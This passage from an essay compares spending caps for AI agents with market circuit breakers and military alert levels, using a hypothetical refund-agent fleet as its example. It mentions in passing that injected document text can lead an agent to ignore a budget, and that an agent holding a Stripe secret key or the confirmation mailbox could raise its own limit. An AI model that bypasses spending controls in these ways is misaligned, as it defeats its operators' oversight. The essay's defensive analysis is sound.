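| OpenAI | Month | A project or an organisation | Limit takes a short time to act |
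| Anthropic gateway | Day, week, month | One developer | Cost counts only after the model responds |
| Gemini caps (Stephen and Babar) | Month | One project | Delay of about ten minutes |

Like Google Cloud, OpenAI now offers both spend alerts and hard limits. In an older discussion on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user quotes documentation for a monthly budget that sent alerts but did not stop requests. Anthropic's developer service also has a hard limit. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, once customers reach the limit they have set, the service refuses requests until the limit resets or they raise it.

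Amazon's general budgeting tool can send warnings and block new resources, but AWS updates the figures it relies on only up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. The accounting agent's whole run could have fitted between two updates.

Shorter delays also matter when agents spend quickly. Google's ten-minute delay would let through about $8,000 at the accounting agent's pace and $100,000 at the refund fleet's. Stripe's possible 30-second lag would let the fleet pay out $5,000.

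Anthropic's gateway checks a developer's total before each request, but adds the cost only after the model has responded. This allows stale authorization, which the irreversibility budget avoids by reserving the money first. Similarly, when an agent gives another party permission to draw money from its wallet, Circle counts the full amount as soon as the agent submits the permission. However, Circle's limits don't cancel permissions the agent granted earlier.

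The final price may also be higher than the one the system checked. Stripe gives the example of a seller who charges $92 for a purchase that Stripe authorised at $75. The customer can dispute the extra $17, but if the card had only $75 left, it has already gone over its limit.

Companies also have to decide what happens when the system can't read the total. By default, Anthropic's gateway lets requests through if its spending database doesn't respond within two seconds, so that a database failure doesn't stop everyone's work. Companies using the gateway can set it to refuse requests instead. For a retailer paying refunds, refusing seems wiser, since customers can wait an hour for their money but the retailer may not get a mistaken payment back.

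A limit set for a group may also apply to each member separately, not to the group's total. If a company sets a limit of $100 a day for a group of 50 contractors on Anthropic's gateway, each contractor can spend $100, for a total of $5,000 a day. Google Cloud's spend cap can't cover a whole organisation's bill, but OpenAI's organisation limit covers all of a customer's projects together.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking several totals before an agent makes a call: one for each pass through its reasoning loop, one for each task and one for each day. At about $3 a call, a $100 task limit on the reconciliation job would have stopped the accounting agent after roughly 30 calls, or less than ten seconds. AWS also suggests slowing agents down as they approach the daily budget, and stopping abruptly only when a single session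 is out of control.

### Enforcement outside the agent

A company can't rely on an agent to enforce its own budget or its own cap on each action. The agent may be stuck in a loop, or hidden text in a document may have led it to ignore the limit. AWS therefore recommends enforcing budgets at the same gateway that checks single actions. TechInformed reports that developers can set limits on AWS's new payment sessions before the agent runs, and that AWS enforces them in the underlying infrastructure.

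Fireblocks, which provides wallets for digital money, warns customers that its payment agent has no spending limit in its code. The agent doesn't hold the wallet's keys, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks checks the amount against the owner's rules. Those rules still apply if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent.

Using a fleet of agents adds another reason to enforce the limit outside them. In a fleet of 200 refund agents, each can track its own payments, but it can't work out the fleet's total without information about the other 199. If all 200 have to consult a shared total anyway, the system that keeps it might as well refuse any payment that would take it over the limit.

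The SEC reached a similar conclusion about brokers. Some had let customers send orders straight to an exchange, relying on the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to keep the controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers who are also registered brokers.

The company must also stop the agent from changing the limit. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change to the rules. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm a change, but this works only if the agent can't read that mailbox. On Stripe, software can raise a card's limit by sending a request with the account's secret key, so an agent with this key can raise its own limit.

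Fireblocks also recommends keeping little money in each agent's wallet and topping it up on a schedule. An agent then can't spend more than its balance, even if the rules contain a mistake. This is a simple way to limit a running total, but, as with other per-agent limits, a busy agent could run out while others still have money.

### A daily budget for the refund fleet

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agents a shared budget of $120,000 a day, 50% more than they normally spend. The agents keep their $50 cap, and the system reserves the money for each refund before paying it. For refunds, the retailer can just count dollars, cautiously assuming it won't get any of the money back.

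The price feed fails at midday, when the fleet has paid out $40,000 and has $80,000 left in its budget. The agents then pay out $10,000 a minute, so they use up the rest in eight minutes, after 1,600 refunds of $50, and the system refuses the next one. Without the budget, they would have paid out another $600,000 by one o'clock. If the retailer had instead limited each agent to 40 refunds a day, each would have had about 30 left at midday, and together they could have paid out another $300,000.

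A warning at 75% of the budget would arrive when the total reached $90,000, five minutes after the feed failed. Staff would have only three minutes to respond before the budget ran out. Even if nobody saw the warning, the fleet could spend no more than the remaining $30,000.

The budget delays refunds for customers who need one that afternoon. On a normal day, the retailer would pay another $40,000 to about 2,000 people, who now have to wait until someone approves more money or the budget resets. The same would happen on the day of a product recall. And if nobody has repaired the feed when the budget resets, the agents can spend the next day's $120,000 in twelve minutes.

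## The case for automatic halts: circuit breakers in markets

To set a budget, the retailer has to decide in advance how much its agents should spend. A circuit breaker requires less foresight, because it reacts to a disturbance, such as a sudden rise in refunds or fall in share prices.

American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. An exchange that uses one can halt trading without knowing why prices are falling or who is selling. This helps in an emergency, when the cause is often unclear. Knight Capital's staff, for example, left their router trading while they looked for the fault.

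A halt also gives brokers time to contact their clients and get new instructions or more money to back their positions, as *Critical Market Crashes* explains. It may also calm a panic. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare some market falls to bank runs, because investors can sell out of fear that others will sell first, even if nothing has happened to the companies whose shares they hold. The three economists still call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied", although exchanges have used them for decades.

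### Market-wide halts and price bands

The US market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes, only the 20% threshold applies.

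A second system, called limit up-limit down (LULD), covers individual shares. It sets a price band around each share's reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the past five minutes. The band extends 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25.00, which cannot trade below $23.75 or above $26.25.

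Suppose the lowest offer to sell a share falls to $23.75. The share then enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

In 2025, shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, or about 43 per trading day. So in roughly nine cases out of ten, the limit state ended within 15 seconds without a pause. A company could do the same with its agents by holding the next action for a few seconds before stopping the whole fleet.

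The band blocks trades at prices far from recent ones, because such trades are often mistakes. But sometimes a price should move a lot. If a company announces that its only drug has failed, its shares may be worth half as much, and a band alone would keep people from trading at the right price. *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023) explains, on behalf of the exchanges, that they combined the bands with pauses to allow for such changes. After the pause, trading can restart at a new price.

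### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known success of an automatic halt was a five-second pause on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. In their joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gave a central role to one large sale of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500.

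The seller was an asset manager that wanted to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio against further falls. It used a program to sell 75,000 contracts. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

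Many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which usually hold contracts very briefly. They soon began reselling the contracts to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. The price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds to let more orders arrive. The market reopened with buyers offering 1,056.50, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

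The software had no information about the asset manager's plans, and the pause did not depend on knowing the cause, which people still disputed nearly five months later. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading, and less than 9% of trading during the sale.

The price had been falling for several minutes and turned right after the pause, which suggests the pause may have helped. One recovery is limited evidence, though, since the price might have turned anyway.

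The pause did not protect the rest of the market. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and a few traded for as little as a cent. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% above or below those just before the worst of the crash. They also introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which LULD has since replaced.

### Limits that rise with the activity

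The asset manager's program tried to limit its sales to 9% of the market's trading, but those sales increased the trading. When one firm bought a contract from the program and sold it to a second firm, which sold it to a third, the exchange counted three trades, so the program could sell more in the next minute.

A simple calculation shows how this can get out of hand. Let *B* be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute anyway, and *s* the number that the program sells. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *k* trades, including the first sale. If the program settles at a steady pace, then

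*s* = 0.09 × (*B* + *k* × *s*), so *s* = 0.09 × *B* / (1 − 0.09 × *k*)

If buyers keep what they buy, *k* is 1 and the program sells about 10% of *B*. If each contract changes hands ten times, *k* is 10 and the program sells 90% of *B*, though it still makes up only 9% of total trading. If *k* is above 11.1, the program keeps speeding up and never reaches a steady pace.

CME's point that the sale stayed below 9% of trading is therefore weak evidence that it was harmless. The calculation doesn't show that the sale caused the crash either, because it doesn't account for how many other people were selling or how many wanted to buy.

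Companies could easily make the same mistake with agents. Suppose the retailer halts its refund agents whenever they pay out more in a minute than twice the average of the previous five minutes. This rule catches the faulty price feed, because refunds jump all at once. But if a fault made refunds grow by 20% a minute, each minute's total would be only about 1.7 times the recent average, so the rule would never trigger. After half an hour, the agents would be paying out more than 200 times as much as usual.

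LULD has a similar weakness, because its reference price follows the market. A large company's share price could fall by 1% every minute without leaving its 5% band, and the share would lose about 45% of its value in an hour. The market-wide breaker would catch such a fall in the S&P 500, because it compares the index with the previous day's close.

A fixed reference can be out of date. For the refund fleet, it seems sensible to use both kinds of reference: recent minutes to catch a jump, and a normal day to catch a slow climb.

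### August 2015

The early results of LULD were mixed. The exchanges said in an SEC filing that they believe it has reduced the harm from sudden price moves. But an SEC white paper on LULD's introduction found many limit states and pauses soon after the market opened, and the paper's data suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades.

The system's worst day was 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the open and the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. That count comes from an SEC research note, which the law firm Katten dates to that December. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, only 220 of the pauses were in ordinary shares and similar securities. The other 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most such products are funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one.

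The price of a fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings because trading firms profit from any gap. If the fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. That morning they often couldn't, because nearly half of the shares the funds held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, where other safeguards had delayed the opening. The firms also couldn't be sure what the funds were worth. So a halt in one place made prices less reliable elsewhere and led to more halts. The delayed openings don't explain everything, since the price of a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung widely although all its shares had opened on time.

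The pauses were meant to bring buyers back, but many stayed away. In *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, the trade association SIFMA reports that Eric Noll, who ran a brokerage firm, said market makers (the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell) often did not take part in the auctions that restarted trading. The price then fell again, causing another pause.

NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* suggested aligning the halt procedures for shares, funds and futures, and adding a market-wide breaker based on the number of halted securities. A company with many agents could similarly halt all of them once enough have been halted individually. One halted agent may have an odd task, but twenty halted within a minute probably share a problem.

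Some pauses occurred simply because the exchanges had chosen a poor starting point for the first price band of any share that didn't trade in the opening auction. They now use the previous day's closing price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75% after the change. Calmer markets may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that many earlier pauses were false alarms.

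Other settings have stayed in place despite evidence against them. Exchange-traded products get the narrower 5% band only if they trade more than $2 million a day on average. Jarkowski says regulators first adopted this figure in the rush after the flash crash, without a proper study. When the exchanges later studied it, they found that the less traded funds, excluding those that use borrowing to magnify their returns, had slightly steadier prices than the large companies that already had the narrower band. In 2023 the exchanges proposed moving nearly all the funds to the narrower band, but the Operating Committee's report for 2025 still describes the $2 million rule.

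### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the new system, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker the next day.

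China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. A 5% fall halted trading and a 7% fall closed the market, so anyone who still wanted to sell had good reason to do so as soon as the first halt ended. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second causes only another short halt. China's first threshold was also lower, so smaller falls could stop the market.

Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told MIT Sloan that the experiment was clearly unsuccessful but wondered whether a better design could have avoided the trouble.

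### The magnet effect

Many economists suspect that a circuit breaker can speed up a fall. If traders expect a halt soon, they may sell at once to avoid getting stuck with their shares. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that selling early in this way can make prices less stable. He also found that if a halt covers only the main market, traders may move to a smaller one and make prices less stable there.

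*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed model with two groups of investors, one more optimistic about the market than the other. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. If bad news arrives during a halt, they can't sell and could lose more than they own. To avoid this, they have to sell shares to the pessimists and pay off their debts before the halt begins, but the pessimists will only buy at a lower price.

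When the market is far from the threshold, a halt is unlikely and the optimists keep most of their borrowed money. As the market gets closer, bad news both makes the shares less valuable and makes a halt more likely, which leads the optimists to sell. Prices therefore react more strongly to the same news, and trading increases. In their 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues had already concluded that a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

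According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall. They do harm when people trade for good reasons, such as sharing risk, and can help when people mostly speculate irrationally. The model therefore doesn't imply that exchanges should abolish them.

Chen and colleagues say their own data support the model, but the wider evidence is mixed. Much of it comes from limits on how far a single share may move in a day. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier studies and finds no consensus. One Taiwanese study found that share prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Another found it near both limits. A study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices instead tended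 to turn back near the limit. According to *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), researchers in Tehran found that institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors.

It is hard to test whether a price limit causes prices to accelerate toward it, because a price near its limit has usually moved fast already. If it keeps accelerating, the cause may be the news and not the limit.

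*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that the magnet effect is weaker if the exchange halts trading when prices become too volatile, instead of when they reach a particular level. Traders then have no fixed price to race towards.

### March 2020

The US market-wide breaker had its most serious test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, triggering a 15-minute halt each time. The decline never reached the 13% threshold, although the index closed 12% down on 16 March.

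A working group set up by the exchanges reviewed the four halts and concluded in 2021 that they seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds unchanged. The exchanges had designed and run the system, so they were not neutral. Four halts are also too few to show what would have happened without them, especially because governments and central banks were announcing emergency measures at the same time.

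These halts are a poor test of the magnet effect too. On three of the four days, the index reached the threshold within minutes of the market opening, because most of the bad news had arrived overnight, so traders had little time to see a halt coming and rush to sell. The halt on 18 March came in the middle of the day.

Chen asked whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". A pause can help if people are selling because of panic or a faulty program. In March 2020 they had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a 15-minute pause could not change that.

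### Recent halts and rule changes

On 6 November 2026, during a worldwide fall in technology shares, South Korea's KOSPI index dropped more than 8% within about three minutes of opening, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. This was the tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). After so many halts, investors have presumably learned to expect them, which should make any magnet effect stronger.

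The exchange also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, that restricts program trading without closing the market to everyone else. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange used one at 9:34 a.m. that day, shortly after trading resumed. It used another on 23 November, when the index was down about 5%. *触发熔断，亚太股市上演黑色星期一* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, reports that the exchange suspended program sell orders for five minutes.

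In the US, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) had no substantive changes in 2025, but longer trading hours have since required new rules. Exchanges moved to 23-hour trading, five days a week, in December 2026 (The National, *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week*, 2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m.

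These overnight bands are much wider than the daytime ones, and they don't move. The exchanges set them from two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $25 and rises to $28 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $20.00 and $33.60.

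If a share's price reaches a band overnight, trading does not pause automatically. An exchange can choose to halt the share, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night. A five-minute pause at 2 a.m. would bring back few traders. The SEC approved this arrangement partly because the next session is likely to have more buyers and sellers.

### A circuit breaker for the refund fleet

In an average minute, the retailer's 200 agents pay out about $56 in refunds. Suppose the retailer installs a circuit breaker that stops all refunds when the agents together pay out more than $2,000 in a minute, but its payment data arrive five minutes late.

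When the price feed fails, the agents start paying out $10,000 a minute and pass the threshold after 12 seconds. The software only finds out five minutes later. By then the fleet has paid out $52,000, and the delay accounts for $50,000 of it. In general,

*loss before the halt* = *rate of loss* × (*time to reach the threshold* + *delay in the data*)

With data that arrived within five seconds, the retailer would have lost less than $3,000.

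Even the slow circuit breaker does better here than the $120,000 daily budget, which would have let the agents pay out another $80,000 if the feed failed at midday. The circuit breaker also leaves money for legitimate refunds in the afternoon. But it can miss a slower fault. If each agent issued a mistaken $50 refund every ten minutes, the fleet would pay out $1,000 a minute and never reach the threshold. With only the circuit breaker, the retailer would lose $720,000 between midday and midnight, whereas the budget would stop the refunds after 80 minutes. The retailer should probably have both a circuit breaker and a daily budget.

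The retailer also has to decide how a halt ends. Exchanges can restart on a timer because a pause gives people a chance to place new orders, but the refund agents would return to the same faulty feed. If the halt ended automatically after five minutes, the fleet would pay out another $52,000 before the next halt. With six halts in the first hour, the retailer would lose $312,000. So a person should check the feed before the agents restart. If a real product recall caused the surge, that person can let the refunds continue.

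The retailer could copy the sidecar and suspend only refunds by AI agents, while its human staff keep serving customers who phone.

A halt works much better if the company can still undo what happened before it. After the flash crash, exchanges could cancel the worst trades. The retailer could get a similar benefit by holding each refund in a queue for ten minutes before sending the money, a wait few customers would notice. The circuit breaker would then stop the fleet while all of the mistaken refunds were still in the queue, and staff could cancel them.

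A circuit breaker with a five-minute delay could have limited the accounting agent, which spent more than $800 a minute, to a bill of around $4,000 instead of $50,000. That loss would have been permanent but affordable. The same delay would be useless against an agent that deleted a company's only copy of its customer records in 30 seconds, or sent a confidential file to thousands of people. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulated purchasing agents had finished most of their buying before the delayed loss data could be used to stop them.

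## The case for graded levels of authority: military alerts

A circuit breaker leaves the refund agents either running or stopped. Military alert systems have several declared levels, each of which changes what crews and commanders may do without further approval. The best known is DEFCON ("defense readiness condition"), which the US military has used since 1959.

### How DEFCON works

The DEFCON alert scale has five levels, from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, introduced the scale because each command had its own readiness conditions. According to a declassified history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, these differences could have caused great confusion in an emergency. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the change to muddled communications during an air-defence exercise called Top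 Hand.

Raising the alert level puts prepared plans into effect. A 1964 checklist published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, sets out what an Air Force wing had to do at each level. A declared level can also bring new permissions. In 1959, Canada agreed that American fighters could carry nuclear air-to-air weapons into its airspace whenever NORAD's commander had declared a high enough state of readiness, so nobody had to negotiate over each flight.

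Most of the steps in a military alert are routine. When the US went to DEFCON 3 in October 1973, Bruce Blair was on duty in an underground missile launch centre in Montana. He and his fellow officer checked the message with other launch centres, made sure the blast doors were closed, took their launch keys and code cards out of the safes and laid them on the console. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that this would save a little time if a launch order came, since an officer might forget the combination to his padlock. On Guam, the bomber navigator Steve Winkle assumed at first that the alert was another exercise. The only difference he could see was that no senior officers had come to watch.

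Returning to normal requires a separate decision, and different commands may make it at different times. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, stayed at DEFCON 2 until 15 November 1962, more than two weeks after the worst of the Cuban missile crisis. The worldwide alert of 1973 ended after two days, but the fleet in the Mediterranean kept its alert level until mid-November.

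Graded levels suit work where the right amount of freedom changes from day to day. The refund agents' $50 cap is the same on a quiet day as during a product recall. With levels, the retailer could write down in advance what its agents may do in each situation and train its staff accordingly. In an emergency, someone would only have to choose the level. That person could also use information that a running total doesn't include, such as a phone call from the supplier of the price feed.

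A higher alert level need not apply to all forces. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers during an attempt to trim a tree in the demilitarised zone. The US raised the alert level for its forces in Korea but not elsewhere, and the crisis was mostly over within three days.

### Side effects and signals

Declaring an alert level triggers every step on its list, including unwanted ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials chose a worldwide DEFCON 3 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases, according to Blair, although the military knew it was a poor fit. The order also restricted the movements of the president and vice president, shut the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters, and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, even though nuclear bombers were no use against hijackers.

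Sensible rules can also clash once an alert brings them together. In 1973, to keep secret war orders safe, an officer holding them had to have another officer with him until guards took charge of the aircraft. Ed MacNeil flew a nuclear bomber with a crew of two, so neither man could sleep, or go to the toilet alone, until half past six in the evening. By then they had slept less than two hours out of 36. MacNeil later wrote that he was growing uneasy, because the weather was bad and the aircraft was heavier than he had ever flown it.

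Leaders have also used alerts to send messages. The 1973 alert came during a war between Israel and its neighbours, after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Washington that he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his colleagues ordered DEFCON 3 as a warning. Soviet troops never came. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, call Brezhnev's statement a bluff and the alert an overreaction. If they are right, the troops would have stayed at home even without the alert. By their account, President Nixon took no part in the decision because he was drunk.

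Nixon had tried a secret alert in October 1969. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, describe it as a test of his theory that he could gain concessions by seeming willing to do anything to end the Vietnam War. The Soviet Union did not help him. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible because the two countries were not in a crisis.

The US had by then put forces on alert "almost routinely" for two decades, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021). Frequent alerts tire the people who carry them out and make it harder for outsiders to tell a signal from real preparations. A company would make the same mistake if its managers raised the level of its agents mainly to show a regulator they were being careful.

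The most dangerous of these alerts came during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. SAC went to DEFCON 2 while most other American forces were at DEFCON 3, and more than nine in ten of its weapons systems were ready to launch within an hour. The Soviet Union also raised its alert level, though not as high. Burr and Kimball conclude that neither leader wanted war but that accidents or miscalculations could have started one. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) points out that there were false warnings of attack during the crisis, some involving NORAD, and that hardly anyone knew of them for many years.

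### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s, the US had a staged procedure for ambiguous warnings. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to look at the data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and began steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

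*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts the conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

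The four conferences had different causes. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In November, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test somehow reached the live displays. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The military uses separate code names for alert levels in exercises, such as "Fast Pace" for DEFCON 2, but these can't help when simulated missiles appear on live displays. The third conference, in March 1980, followed a Soviet training launch.

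The fourth began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, the officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had reported a launch, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Investigators later blamed a 46-cent chip, which had changed some of the zeros to 2s in a routine message about the number of missiles.

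The duty officer at the Pentagon then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But that conference had its own list of steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Protective steps sometimes started before the senior people had met. A White House memo in the National Security Archive's collection records that in March 1980, SAC's readiness changed two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The conference took only five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that officers kept this false warning from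 reaching a threat assessment conference, but some SAC crews had again started their engines.

Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines early. Bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack, crews can shut the engines down again, and launching an attack would need many further decisions by senior leaders. The same reasoning applies to agents. Software can hold refunds in a queue on weak evidence because staff can release them an hour later.

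Even so, the Air Force changed the procedure. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the sensors. NORAD also installed a display that let its own staff see the messages it was sending, which they had been unable to do before.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter to expect more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who had written about such alerts in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), was less confident. He argued that officials blamed chips and individuals for faults in the system's design, and that the same false alerts could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.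 According to the Hudson Institute, Sagan calls the difficulty of interpreting such episodes "the catch 22 of close calls", because each one is evidence both that errors happen and that people catch them.

A warning also nearly reached the president by telephone despite the official stages. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from calling him about a reported 2,200 Soviet missiles when an aide rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, but Daryl Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980.

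Blair identified a subtler weakness. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them were enough for high confidence in an attack. During a tense period, when a mistake would matter most, the intelligence might already count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to cause a false alarm.

### The Soviet side in 1983

In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he thought the US would not begin a nuclear war with so few. A simple threshold might also have screened out five missiles, but only on the assumption that a small number is harmless, whereas Petrov found a small number implausible. Someone watching the refund fleet could reason as Petrov did. Ordinary refunds vary in size and average $20, so thousands of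 refunds for exactly $50 look more like a fault than like customer requests.

That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the steps towards nuclear war. Its scale and realism worried Soviet observers, but historians dispute how much. Some think Soviet leaders came close to believing the exercise was cover for a real attack. Others think Soviet forces took precautions but their leaders never seriously expected war.

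The Soviet Union was also using a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes it as drawing on many military, political and economic indicators. If those included American readiness, a precautionary American alert would have raised the program's estimate of the risk, and a Soviet alert in response would have given the Americans a reason to raise their alert level again. Journalists had asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction after the false warnings of 1980, and an unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

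### Troop limits and the Zapad exercise

European countries try to avoid such misunderstandings by warning each other of large exercises. The Vienna Document is a political agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the US. It bases the level of scrutiny on the number of troops. Governments must give notice of activities involving at least 9,000 troops and allow observers at 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). A 1975 agreement required notice only above 25,000. The total matters because each unit in such an exercise may be doing ordinary training.

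RUSI, a London defence institute, reports in *Zapad-2017* (2017) that Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops before their Zapad exercise that year. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* estimates that about 48,000 took part. According to another RUSI article, the declared total left out at least 19,000 airborne troops, although their commander had said publicly that they would take part, and the Baltic Fleet's forces could add another 11,700. Together with the declared troops, these would bring the total to more than 43,000.

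NATO officials suspected Russia of splitting the exercise to stay below the limit, according to Romeo Squared's *Russia denies access for observers to Zapad 2017* (2017), a blog post citing The Baltic Times. Belarus invited observers from seven countries, but RFE/RL (2017) quotes NATO's view that such efforts "fall short".

Russia and Belarus did their own counting, and the rules leave room to argue about what to count. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* notes that air and naval forces mostly fall outside the agreement. If the refund agents reported their own totals, the retailer would have the same problem. The payment system should instead count every refund that draws on the retailer's money, whatever project or campaign the agents assign it to.

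The OSCE says members should reissue the agreement at least every five years, but the 2011 version remains the latest. Forty-three states declared in December 2020 that they wanted to update it, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Russia has had other priorities. The Russian think tank PIR Center (2022) wanted any revision to cover naval forces and inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe, but also suggested that Russia could be more open about its unannounced readiness checks.

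In February 2022, the three Baltic states used the agreement to ask Belarus about Russian forces exercising on its territory. According to another copy of *Vienna Document*, Russia's ambassador replied that the forces were too small to require notification. Russia invaded Ukraine later that month, partly from Belarus.

### Levels for AI agents

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a system of levels for military AI agents, in which the agents lose authority as human control over them weakens. This differs from DEFCON, where a higher level usually gives crews more authority.

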